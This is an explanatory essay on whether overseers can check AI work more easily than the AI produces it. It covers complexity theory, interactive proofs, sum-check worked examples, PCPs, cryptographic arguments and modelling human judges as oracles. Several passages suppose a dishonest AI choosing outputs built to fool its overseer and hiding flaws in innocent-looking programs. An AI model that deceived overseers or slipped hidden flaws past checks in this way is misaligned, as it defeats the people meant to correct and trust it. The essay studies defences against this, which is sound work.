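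The actual algorithm needs far larger inputs than this. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every assignment. The main version in OpenAI's paper tries every assignment until the number of variables reaches at least $2^{10^{10}}$. A version in an appendix, which achieves the stated bound, does the same whenever there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm is therefore no faster than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

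A refutation can thus settle how a gap grows without changing the gap at any input size people will meet. A method can also narrow the gap in practice without changing how it grows in the worst case. Practical 3-SAT programs use conflict-driven clause learning, which sets variables one after another until they contradict a condition, then records a new condition that rules out the same mistake elsewhere. It takes exponential time on some inputs, but it often solves engineering problems with many thousands of variables. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it. The gap that matters to an overseer is the one on inputs that actually arise, which neither ETH nor its refutation measures.

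### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that even a proof of P ≠ NP would lend little support to the general claim that checking is easier than producing. By definition, NP contains the problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so the proof would show only that finding an answer can be harder than checking it when checking is already easy.

His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts.

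Even when a property is decidable, it can be easy to produce something that has it and yet have no known fast way to check. For example, a computer can multiply two 200-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second. But no one has published a fast way for someone who sees only the product to check whether it has exactly two prime factors without finding the factors.

In Wentworth's examples, the producer chooses the object and can pick one that is easy to make, whereas in the P versus NP problem, somebody else supplies the input and the prover must find an answer for it. When both parties face the same yes-or-no question about the same input, checking can never be harder than deciding, since the verifier can always decide the question without help, but this guarantee doesn't apply when the producer chooses the object.

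AI systems do both kinds of work. A system that factors a given number can't choose its input, but an engineer who asks for a secure program lets the system choose among countless programs. Some of the secure ones may be very hard to recognise as secure, so Wentworth's objection applies directly to requests like the engineer's.

### Can the overseer ask for something easier to check?

Christiano answers that an overseer doesn't have to accept everything that satisfies the request. Suppose the overseer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The overseer can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts. Similarly, the producer of the 400-digit number can hand over the two primes, along with certificates that they are prime.

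The Linux operating system already applies this rule. Users can load small programs into its core, where a faulty program could crash the whole machine. Before such a program runs, a component called the eBPF verifier tries to establish that the program will end and will use only the memory it is allowed to use. The verifier rejects any program for which it can't establish this, including some harmless ones, which programmers then have to rewrite.

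Such a checker is sound but not complete over arbitrary programs. A weaker kind of completeness matters in practice, in which an honest producer can nearly always find *some* version of the work that the checker accepts. Small programs usually have such a version. It is much less clear that the most valuable work of advanced AI does, since a system might discover a good plan for reasons that it can't put in a checkable form. In that case, requiring checkable work would give up some of the benefit. Certain properties of whole AI systems may have no checkable version at all.

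A second reply is that an overseer needs to judge single cases, while Turing's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People can easily see that the "hello" program halts. Wentworth answers that the cases may come from an adversary. A dishonest system can choose the output most likely to fool the overseer, so a method that works on typical programs may fail on the ones the overseer receives. But this argument is strongest against an overseer who must answer yes or no every time. An overseer who rejects everything doubtful is at risk only from unsafe programs that look obviously safe.

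Christiano argues that security flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points them out. If a reviewer can't follow the explanation, the person who found the flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the program. He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that, with an explanation, lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly.

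Wentworth objects that reviewers would rarely notice the cases that defeat them, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Christiano responds that if undetectable tricks were common, people should also be finding tricks that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only a specialist can follow. Looking for these harder tricks is a reasonable test, but the contest is a weak version of it because its entries are short programs written by people. A much more capable system may be able to write subtler ones.

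An overseer usually wants to know that a program has no serious flaws, which can be hard to check even if each flaw is easy to confirm. A flaw is a certificate for the claim "this program is unsafe", but there may be no short certificate for "this program is safe", which is a claim about every input. An overseer who fixes every flaw that an AI reports still doesn't know whether others remain.

Their disagreement over everyday examples has the same source. Wentworth points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegation. As with random sampling, it is enough only when a single failure does little harm.

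### A proof of 200 terabytes

A machine can check the certificates for some claims, but only with an enormous amount of computation. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In the 1980s, the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that this is impossible, because no such colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, although one does for the numbers from 1 to 7,824.

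This is a 3-SAT problem. Each number gets a variable that is true for red and false for blue. Each triple, such as 3, 4, 5, gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so there are 18,944 conditions.

For 7,824, the certificate is the colouring itself. It takes up less than a kilobyte at one bit per number, and a computer can check all the triples almost instantly. For 7,825, the claim is that none of the $2^{7825}$ colourings works. Heule, Kullmann and Marek split the problem into about a million cases and processed them on 800 processor cores for two days. The proof, in a format that an independent program can check, came to almost 200 terabytes.

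| | Numbers up to 7,824 | Numbers up to 7,825 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a suitable colouring exists | no suitable colouring exists |
| Certificate | under 1 kilobyte | almost 200 terabytes |
| Work to check it | a moment on a laptop | about 16,000 processor-hours |

Finding the proof took about 35,000 processor-hours, and checking it took nearly half as long. The list of conditions fits in about 100 kilobytes, so the proof is some two billion times longer than the list. Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, but a checker has to rebuild the full proof from it, and the extra computing time offsets much of the saving in storage. In 2017, Heule solved another colouring problem, Schur Number Five, with a proof of two petabytes, ten times as long as this one.

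A single example can't prove that such claims always need long certificates, and the Pythagorean result may have a much shorter proof. A proof's length also depends on the language it is written in. If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole, as counting shows. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that a proof of this fact by resolution, the simple rule of inference behind many 3-SAT programs, needs exponentially many steps. The same fact has a short proof in a richer language that can express counting. So an overseer has reason to ask for a proof in another form before concluding that a claim would take too much computation to check.

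### Which tasks the claim holds for

Checking has the largest advantage over producing when the task is to find one object among a huge number of candidates and a quick test can identify a good one. The advantage shrinks when the answer depends on all of the input or all of the candidates. Checking can be harder than producing when the producer chooses the object and doesn't reveal how it was made.

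| Task | What the checker receives | Producing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a given 400-digit number | the two factors | no known practical method; one multiplication |
| Sort a million records | the sorted list | about 20 million comparisons; about a million, plus a check that no record has changed or gone missing |
| Add up a column of figures | the total | the same additions both times |
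| Count the solutions of a 3-SAT instance | a number | a long count; no obvious shortcut, since a list of solutions doesn't show that it is complete |
| Show that no suitable colouring exists up to 7,825 | the 200-terabyte proof | about 35,000 processor-hours; about 16,000 |
| Make a product of two large primes | the product alone | one multiplication, once the primes are chosen; no known fast check |

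A request in ordinary language can fall into several of these categories at once. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system for the shortest route through 200 towns. The company can easily check that the route visits every town and add up its length. Confirming that no shorter route exists may take an enormous amount of computation, because the claim covers every possible route. If the company instead asks for a route of under 3,000 kilometres, the first two checks are enough.

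## How can a checker verify work it could not redo?

A claim such as "no shorter route exists" covers so many cases that the obvious written certificate is far too long to read. Instead of reading it, a verifier can choose tests at random, so that a dishonest prover can't predict them. It can also question the prover, so that each answer restricts what the prover can safely say next. With these methods, the verifier has to accept a small chance that a false claim gets through.

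### Testing a matrix product

For some tasks, such as multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), coin tosses alone are enough to check the answer. To fill in one entry of the product of A and B, you multiply the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and add up the results. If both tables are 1,000 × 1,000, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, or $10^9$ in all. Some methods take only about $n^{2.37}$ steps for n × n tables, but *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes the fastest of them as very complicated and impractical.

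In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker way to check a claimed product C:

1. Toss a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, to get a list x of 1,000 digits.
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by x, and accept if this gives the same list as step 2.

Multiplying a table by a list takes $10^6$ multiplications, and the test does this three times. Twenty tests, each with new coin flips, take $6 \times 10^7$ multiplications, about a seventeenth of the number needed to redo the product.

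If C is correct, it passes every test. If C is wrong anywhere, each test catches it with a probability of at least one half. Here is a small case:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The 51 should be 50. If the coins give x = (0, 1), then Bx is (6, 8) and A(Bx) is (22, 50), but Cx is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects. If they give x = (1, 0), then A(Bx) and Cx are both (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error because the test multiplies the wrong entry by zero. The verifier catches the error with two of the four possible lists.

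The same reasoning works for tables of any size and any number of errors. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong by some amount e, and every coin except the j-th has landed. In row i, the two sides of the comparison then differ by some number s if the last coin gives 0, and by s + e if it gives 1. Since s and s + e can't both be zero, at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. The tests are independent, so all twenty miss an error with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

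Reviewers who recompute a random 1% of the entries would find a single wrong entry only 1% of the time. Freivalds's test does much better because each comparison combines all the entries in a row, so a mistake anywhere in the table can affect the result. But twenty tests take $60n^2$ multiplications, while the standard method takes $n^3$, so redoing the product is quicker for tables narrower than 60.

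A verifier can also use just one test if it chooses from more than two numbers. In the version Thaler gives, the verifier works with remainders modulo a large prime p, picks one random number r, and uses the list 1, r, r², r³ and so on. A row with an error then passes only if r is a root of a certain nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots. For n = 1,000 and a prime near $2^{61}$, the chance of missing an error is less than one in $2 \times 10^{15}$.

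This works only if the prover commits to C before the verifier tosses the coins. A prover who knew the twenty lists in advance could alter C in ways that none of them would reveal.

### Questions with secret answers

Freivalds's test lets the verifier check the answer C without asking the prover anything further. Other claims come with no such answer to check. Suppose a prover says that two networks of 50 points have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. To confirm this by brute force, the verifier would have to try about $3 \times 10^{64}$ relabellings.

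A verifier can check a prover's claim that two networks differ in structure by asking questions. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles that network's labels, and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, the copy carries no information about the coin toss, so the prover is right only half the time. A prover making a false claim therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering twenty such questions correctly. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes on complexity theory, credits this proof to Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson in 1987.

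Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff had introduced such *interactive proofs* two years earlier, and László Babai had independently introduced a slightly different form. Both randomness and interaction matter. If the verifier used no randomness, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, as an ordinary certificate for a problem in NP. Most theorists believe that a verifier that uses randomness but can't ask questions is also limited to problems in NP, although randomness may still save it time, as it does in Freivalds's test.

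### The sum-check protocol, round by round

Most of the powerful interactive proofs rest on the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1989. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made up of zeros and ones.

Let $g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2+x_3$. Its values at the eight 0/1 inputs sum to 6, because two inputs make $x_1x_2$ equal to 1 and four make $x_3$ equal to 1. Both parties do their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Since 101 is prime, two different polynomials of degree at most d in a single variable agree at no more than d values, as in ordinary arithmetic. Two different straight lines, for example, meet at most once.

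In round 1, the prover claims that the sum is 6. It then leaves $x_1$ as an unknown X and adds up g over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives 0 + 1 + X + (X + 1) = 2X + 2. It sends this polynomial to the verifier, which checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum. They do, since 2 + 4 = 6. The polynomial and the claim could still both be false, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for X. The prover must now defend the claim that the sum with $x_1=5$ is 12.

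**Round 2.** With $x_1=5$, the polynomial g is $5x_2+x_3$. The prover keeps $x_2$ as the unknown X, sums over $x_3$, and sends 5X + (5X + 1) = 10X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12, as they should. The verifier picks 7 for X, so the new claim is 10·7 + 1 = 71.

In round 3, g is now $35+x_3$, so the prover sends X + 35. The verifier checks that 35 + 36 = 71 and picks 9, which makes the last claim 44.

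No unknowns remain, so the verifier can compute g(5, 7, 9) = 5 × 7 + 9 = 44 on its own. The result matches, so the verifier accepts. It has evaluated g once, at a point that isn't among the eight inputs in the sum.

Now suppose the prover claims 7 instead of 6. It can't send the true polynomial 2X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 6 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a false one whose values add up to 7, such as 3X + 2. The table shows how this might continue with the same challenges.

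| Round | Challenge | Honest prover sends | Next claim | Dishonest prover sends | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2X + 2 | 12 | 3X + 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 10X + 1 | 71 | 11X + 3 | 80 |
| 3 | 9 | X + 35 | 44 | 2X + 39 | 57 |

Each false polynomial fits the previous false claim, so the dishonest prover passes the check in every round. But at the end the verifier computes 44 instead of 57, so it rejects the claim.

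A lying prover can succeed only if the verifier happens to pick a challenge that makes the next claim true. The lines 3X + 2 and 2X + 2 meet at X = 0, so if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the prover could have answered honestly from then on. At most one challenge in 101 helps the liar in each round, so over three rounds the liar succeeds with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. In general, for v variables, each of degree at most d, and a prime p, the bound is vd/p. Replacing 101 with a prime near $2^{128}$ makes the risk negligible, and the numbers still fit in 16 bytes each.

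This bound depends on two rules. The verifier must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, since a polynomial of degree 100 can be wrong at 0 and 1 and still match the true polynomial at the other 99 values. It must also keep each challenge secret until the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover that knew the challenge would be 5 could send 58X + 25. Modulo 101, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 7, as the false claim requires, but its value at 5 is 12, the true one, so the verifier would not detect the false claim.

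With three variables, the protocol takes more work than adding up eight numbers. With 100 variables, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. The prover, however, must do work proportional to the number of terms.

### From counting to IP = PSPACE

Logical formulas can be turned into polynomials, which makes the protocol useful far beyond sums. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "y and z" becomes yz, "y or z" becomes y + z − yz, and "not y" becomes 1 − y. The formula "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$" turns into $x_1x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3$, which equals 1 on every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 on all others. Its sum over the 0/1 inputs is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, 5 in this case. (The polynomial g gave 6 because, without the last term, it counts the all-true assignment twice.)

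A prover can therefore convince a verifier of the number of solutions to a 3-SAT instance, and can show that there are none by proving that the sum is 0. This method applies to the claim behind the 200-terabyte proof, that no suitable red-and-blue colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The 18,944 conditions mention variables 56,832 times, so by Thaler's formula for the communication in a sum-check, the prover would send about 65,000 numbers. Each must be nearly a kilobyte long, because the prime has to exceed the number of possible colourings to ensure that no nonzero count equals 0 modulo the prime. The total is about 63 megabytes, around one three-millionth the size of the written proof, and a laptop could check it in minutes.

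The interactive proof shortens the verifier's work, but nobody could carry out the prover's part. The straightforward way to compute the prover's messages is to add up about $2^{7825}$ terms, whereas Heule, Kullmann and Marek found their written proof in 35,000 processor-hours.

A verifier can check even more if we ignore how much work the prover does, as theorists did in the 1980s. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, the proof that counting problems are in IP dates from 13 December 1989. On 26 December, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. A verifier who asks questions can therefore check any claim that an algorithm could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the algorithm took.

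One such claim is that Black can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of rounds. Shamir turned its chain of "for some move by Black" and "for every reply by White" into arithmetic using the same idea as for "and" and "or". "For every value of y" means that the statement holds for y = 0 *and* for y = 1, so it becomes a product, and "for some value of y" becomes the expression for "or".

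Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial. After 100 of them, the degree could reach $2^{100}$, and the prover's messages would be too long to read. Alexander Shen kept the degree small by replacing x² and any higher power with x. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, this doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, the only inputs that matter. The verifier can use extra rounds to check that the prover has made the replacement correctly. The verifier never sees a strategy but still learns that Black can win.

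The theorem also shows that a polynomial-time verifier questioning a single prover can't check anything outside PSPACE. This is because an algorithm with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation between the two, one at a time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of being accepted.

### An honest prover with an ordinary computer

These results are of little use for checking an actual machine, since even the honest prover needs more computing power than anyone has. Applying the protocols to easier problems doesn't help much. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the honest prover in earlier protocols took more than polynomial time even on problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory.

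The protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2008 is *doubly efficient*, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the prover. Babai had named his all-powerful prover Merlin, so they called theirs a "muggle", the Harry Potter word for a person without magic. The soundness guarantee holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

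A checker may not always be able to get a short written certificate that a computation was correct. According to *The Sum-Check Protocol*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, theorists don't believe that every computation of T steps has a written proof much shorter than T. For a large class of computations, the checker can get around this by questioning the prover.

The protocol treats a computation as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, and each layer takes its numbers from the one below, down to the inputs. A small circuit might multiply 2 by 3 and 4 by 5, then add the products to get 26. The prover claims that the answer is 26, and the verifier checks this claim layer by layer, from the output down to the inputs.

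1. The two products, 6 and 20, are the values of the line 6 + 14X at X = 0 and X = 1. The prover sends this line. The verifier checks that 6 + 20 = 26, picks a random challenge, say 3, and gets a new claim: at X = 3, the line through the true products has the value 48.
2. This claim is also a sum. The left-hand inputs, 2 and 4, lie on the line 2 + 2U, and the right-hand ones, 3 and 5, on the line 3 + 2U. The value 48 should be the sum, over U = 0 and U = 1, of (5U − 2)(2 + 2U)(3 + 2U). The factor 5U − 2 gives each product the weight it has at X = 3, which is −2 for the first and 3 for the second, and −2 × 6 + 3 × 20 is indeed 48.
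3. The prover and verifier run one round of sum-check on this expression. If the challenge is 2, the prover's polynomial has the value 336, or 33 modulo 101. The verifier works out the same value from the inputs, 8 × 6 × 7, and accepts.

The verifier never computed 2 × 3 or 4 × 5. A prover claiming 27 would have had to send a false line, such as 6 + 15X, and then defend 51 instead of 48 at the next step.

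In a larger circuit, each layer has its own polynomial in several variables, which takes the gates' values at the 0/1 inputs that serve as their labels. Writing $W_i$ for the polynomial of layer i and numbering the layers from the output down, Thaler gives this link between neighbouring layers:

$$W_i(z)=\sum_{b,c}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\big(W_{i+1}(b)+W_{i+1}(c)\big)+\mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,W_{i+1}(b)\,W_{i+1}(c)\Big]$$

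The sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. The polynomials add and mult describe the wiring. For example, when z is the label of an addition gate, add is 1 for the two gates that feed it and 0 for every other pair. Sum-check reduces a claim about the value of $W_i$ at one point to claims about the values of $W_{i+1}$ at two points. Repeating this would double the number of claims at each layer, so the verifier merges the two. It asks the prover for the values of $W_{i+1}$ along the line through both points and tests a single random point on that line. At the bottom layer, $W$ describes the inputs, which the verifier can read directly.

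For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the prover's time is polynomial in S and the verifier's is n times a polynomial in d and log S. Thaler describes later improvements that reduce the prover's time to a multiple of S, little more than running the circuit takes, and the verifier's to roughly n + d log S steps. For a circuit with a trillion gates, 1,000 layers and a million inputs, the verifier needs about 1.04 million steps, ignoring constant factors.

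However, the checker's work grows with the number of layers. If each of the trillion steps had to wait for the one before, the computation would have a trillion layers, and by the same formula checking it would take 40 trillion steps, far more than redoing the work. The protocol therefore works best for computations that many processors could share. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a different doubly efficient proof for long step-by-step computations that use little memory.

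The verifier also needs a short description of the wiring, because it doesn't have time to read a trillion gates. For an irregular circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier read the wiring once in advance and keep a few secret numbers. It can use these for only one proof, then must prepare new ones.

Special-purpose protocols can add even less work for the prover. Suppose a verifier wants to count the groups of three mutual friends in a network of a million people. A fast method multiplies the table of friendships by itself. To use Freivalds's test, the prover would have to send the whole product, which has a trillion entries, although the verifier only wants one number. Thaler describes an interactive proof that needs about 60 rounds of three numbers each. The prover can compute the product by any method and then does a little extra work. Thaler puts the slowdown for this kind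 of proof at a fraction of a percent, whereas the general protocol makes the prover run many times slower. Honest provers therefore don't always have to do a thousand times the work to prove their answers, but so far the proofs that add the least work depend on the particular mathematics of the task.

### Reading a few random places in a proof

A verifier may prefer a written proof to a conversation. In an ordinary proof of a million lines, one false step can invalidate the conclusion, and someone who reads ten random lines has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which two groups of researchers including Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra proved in 1992, shows how to rewrite proofs so that spot checks are likely to catch an error.

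For every problem in NP, the prover can recode its certificate into a longer one, still of polynomial length, that a verifier can check by reading the same number of bits however long the certificate is. A correct certificate always passes. If the claim is false, any certificate the prover writes fails each check with a probability of at least one half, so twenty checks leave about a one-in-a-million chance of error.

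The recoding spreads each mistake over almost the whole proof. For example, the list 3, 1, 4 can be treated as the coefficients of the polynomial 3 + X + 4X² and replaced with a table of the polynomial's values at every X from 0 to 100, modulo 101. If somebody changes the 4 to a 5, the new polynomial agrees with the old one only at X = 0, so 100 of the 101 entries change. A reader who compares the two tables at a single random entry will almost certainly notice the change.

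The prover could write down a table that doesn't come from any such polynomial, so the verifier first runs a *low-degree test*, which reads a few random entries and checks whether they are consistent with a low-degree polynomial. It then tests whether the polynomial encodes a valid certificate, for example by running a sum-check in which the prover has written its answers to all possible challenges into the proof beforehand. These tests still read more than a fixed number of bits, so the last stage of the construction reduces that number by encoding the verifier's own check in the same way.

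The theorem assumes that the proof is complete before the verifier chooses where to look. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is hard to guarantee over a network, where a dishonest prover can wait for each request and invent an answer to suit it. Either the verifier must hold the whole proof, or something must stop the prover from changing it.

Separating two provers has this effect because the verifier can check their answers against each other, and provers that can't communicate can't adjust their answers to match. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier with two isolated provers can check every problem in NEXP, including the one about a route through an exponentially large network. Unlike the provers in a debate, these two share a goal. But isolation is also hard to enforce.

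### Short arguments from cryptography

With a single prover, cryptography can stop changes to the proof. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. For a good one, nobody knows a feasible way to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. In 1992, Joe Kilian combined such a function with the PCP theorem:

1. The prover writes the recoded proof, splits it into pieces and hashes each piece. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. It sends this last hash to the verifier.
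2. The verifier chooses a few random places in the proof.
3. The prover sends the pieces at those places, along with the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the final hash from each piece.
4. The verifier confirms that the final hash is the one it received in step 1, and runs the PCP check on the pieces.

For a proof of about a trillion pieces, the verifier needs only 40 neighbouring hashes, or 1,280 bytes, to check each piece. To inspect 100 pieces, it would need 128 kilobytes of hashes plus the pieces themselves. To change a piece after step 1, the prover would have to find a hash collision.

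The guarantee is weaker than that of an interactive proof. False "proofs" that would pass the check exist, but finding one should take more computing power than any real prover has. Theorists call such a protocol an *argument*. A good reason to accept the weaker guarantee is that an argument can be much shorter than the certificate, a property known as *succinctness*. ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise this branch of cryptography, notes strong evidence that no interactive proof for NP statements in general can be that short.

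Silvio Micali removed the need for a back-and-forth between prover and checker. In his version, the prover hashes its message from step 1 and uses the result to decide which places to open, so it can write down the whole argument and send it to anyone. A cheating prover can't choose convenient places, because any change to the proof changes the hash and therefore the places. But it can keep trying new false proofs until one passes. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, a computer would soon succeed, so designers aim for chances below $2^{-128}$.

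Micali's analysis assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, a stronger assumption than that collisions are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues call the plausibility of achieving this with any real function "highly questionable", citing several theoretical results.

Early versions of these methods were impractical. Thaler estimates that a naive implementation would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. Modern systems mostly avoid the full machinery of the PCP theorem. Many combine sum-check with a *polynomial commitment*, a cryptographic device that fixes a polynomial in advance and later lets the prover show its value at a point the verifier chooses. The resulting SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) are already widely used, notably on public blockchains. Many are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning that the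 verifier learns only that the claim is true. An AI company could use a zero-knowledge argument to prove a fact about a model without publishing the model.

An overseer should consider how capable the prover is before relying on an argument. The main evidence that a hash function is safe is that experts have tried and failed to break it. Theorists had the same kind of evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted in October 2026. An argument's soundness depends on the assumption that the system under supervision can't do what the experts couldn't. Interactive proofs such as that of Goldwasser and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

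### A computation in full mathematical detail

All these methods start from an exact statement of what the prover should have computed. Freivalds's test uses the definition of a matrix product. In sum-check, the verifier must evaluate the polynomial at a random point, and in the layered protocol it must know how the circuit is wired. The PCP theorem and the arguments built on it require a fully specified procedure for deciding whether a certificate is valid.

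Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results don't carry over directly to AI safety because they assume a computation in a well-defined mathematical form, such as a program for a Turing machine. The results break down when some steps of the computation rely on human judgement or an outside database. For example, there are no known gates to replace with additions and multiplications when the question is whether a contract clause is fair to both parties.

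A trained AI model is a fully specified computation, a very long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on known numbers. A company could therefore prove that a particular model, given a particular contract, produced the answer "fair". The proof would show that no one had swapped the model or edited its answer, but it would be just as valid if the model was wrong about the contract.

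## What changes when the checker must ask a person?

To settle whether a contract clause is fair, a verifier needs either a circuit for fairness or somebody to ask.

A contract might say, "The supplier may raise prices on reasonable notice." Software can check that the contract defines "supplier", but nobody has a circuit that can judge whether the clause is fair as a good lawyer would. A lawyer's brain may well follow rules that some enormous circuit could reproduce, but a verifier can't use that circuit because nobody knows what it is.

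### A person as an oracle

Theorists get round this by modelling the person as an oracle, a black-box function O that takes a question, written as a string of bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. An algorithm with access to O writes down a question and gets the answer one step later. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary code. For example, a program could go through a contract of 5,000 clauses, ask O whether each one is fair, and accept if every answer is yes. In a circuit, the calls to O are represented by *oracle gates* alongside the ordinary gates.

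Brown-Cohen and colleagues use oracles to represent people, search results and sensor readings. In their simpler model of human answers, the same question always gets the same answer. In the other, each answer is partly random and independent of the rest, so the verifier can reduce errors by asking again. If 21 lawyers each have an independent 80% chance of judging a clause correctly, their majority is wrong about one time in a thousand.

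### The judge as a polynomial-time algorithm

Most theories of oversight treat the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that can call O. Such a judge follows the rules exactly, however long the contract, and O's ten-thousandth answer is as reliable as its first. Real lawyers get tired, and their answers may depend on a question's wording or on which clause they read before it. The model leaves out these effects because O's answer depends only on the string of bits it receives.

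Bias causes a deeper problem, because O's answers *define* what is correct. If lawyers consistently overlook a certain kind of hidden penalty, a clause with that penalty counts as fair in the model. A sound protocol guarantees only that the verifier reaches the conclusion people would have reached by answering every question, which may be wrong.

Asking more people doesn't correct a mistake they share. If a cleverly worded clause misleads 80% of lawyers, a majority vote of 21 lawyers will be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. UK AISI warns in its research agenda that human judges' biases are highly correlated, over time and between judges. One open problem it lists is whether a debate protocol could block questions that exploit these biases.

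A more cautious model assumes that people answer a small share of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. If the share were 1%, a protocol could report "uncertain" whenever changing 1% of the answers might reverse the conclusion, though someone would still have to justify the 1% figure.

### Where sum-check breaks

A small example shows why the algebraic methods fail with an oracle. Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and the lawyer would call every clause fair except 10. The prover claims that three are fair, so the values of $O(x_1,x_2)$ at the four 0/1 inputs should add up to 3.

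1. The prover leaves $x_1$ as an unknown X and sends the line 2 − X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 1, the numbers of fair clauses in the first and second pairs. They add up to 3, so the verifier continues.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 5. The prover must now defend a claim about O(5, 0) + O(5, 1), but the contract has no clause (5, 0).
3. After a second challenge, say 7, the verifier has to work out O(5, 7) without the prover's help. The lawyer can't say whether clause (5, 7) is fair, because there is no such clause.

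When the verifier had the formula $x_1x_2+x_3$, it could substitute any numbers it liked. It could try to build a similar formula from the lawyer's answers:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde O(x_1,x_2)={}&O(0,0)(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+O(0,1)(1-x_1)x_2\\&+O(1,0)\,x_1(1-x_2)+O(1,1)\,x_1x_2\end{aligned}$$

This polynomial agrees with the lawyer on all four real clauses. Its value at (5, 7) is the sum of the four answers multiplied by 24, −28, −30 and 35 respectively, which is 24 − 28 + 35 = 31. But the verifier needs all four answers to calculate this, and with those it could count the fair clauses directly. If the questions were 100 bits long, it would need $2^{100}$ answers. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier couldn't check it without those answers.

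The method would work again if a trusted source supplied values of the polynomial. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that IP = PSPACE still holds when the parties can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, which is a polynomial like this one. A lawyer can't supply those values, and verdicts on 99 clauses don't determine the verdict on the hundredth.

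### What a single prover can't prove

A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992), Chang, Chor and colleagues considered an oracle whose answer to each question is set once by a coin toss. They proved that, with probability 1, single-prover interactive proofs with such an oracle cannot verify every problem that PSPACE machines can solve with the same oracle. So no cleverer protocol could repair the failure of sum-check for every oracle.

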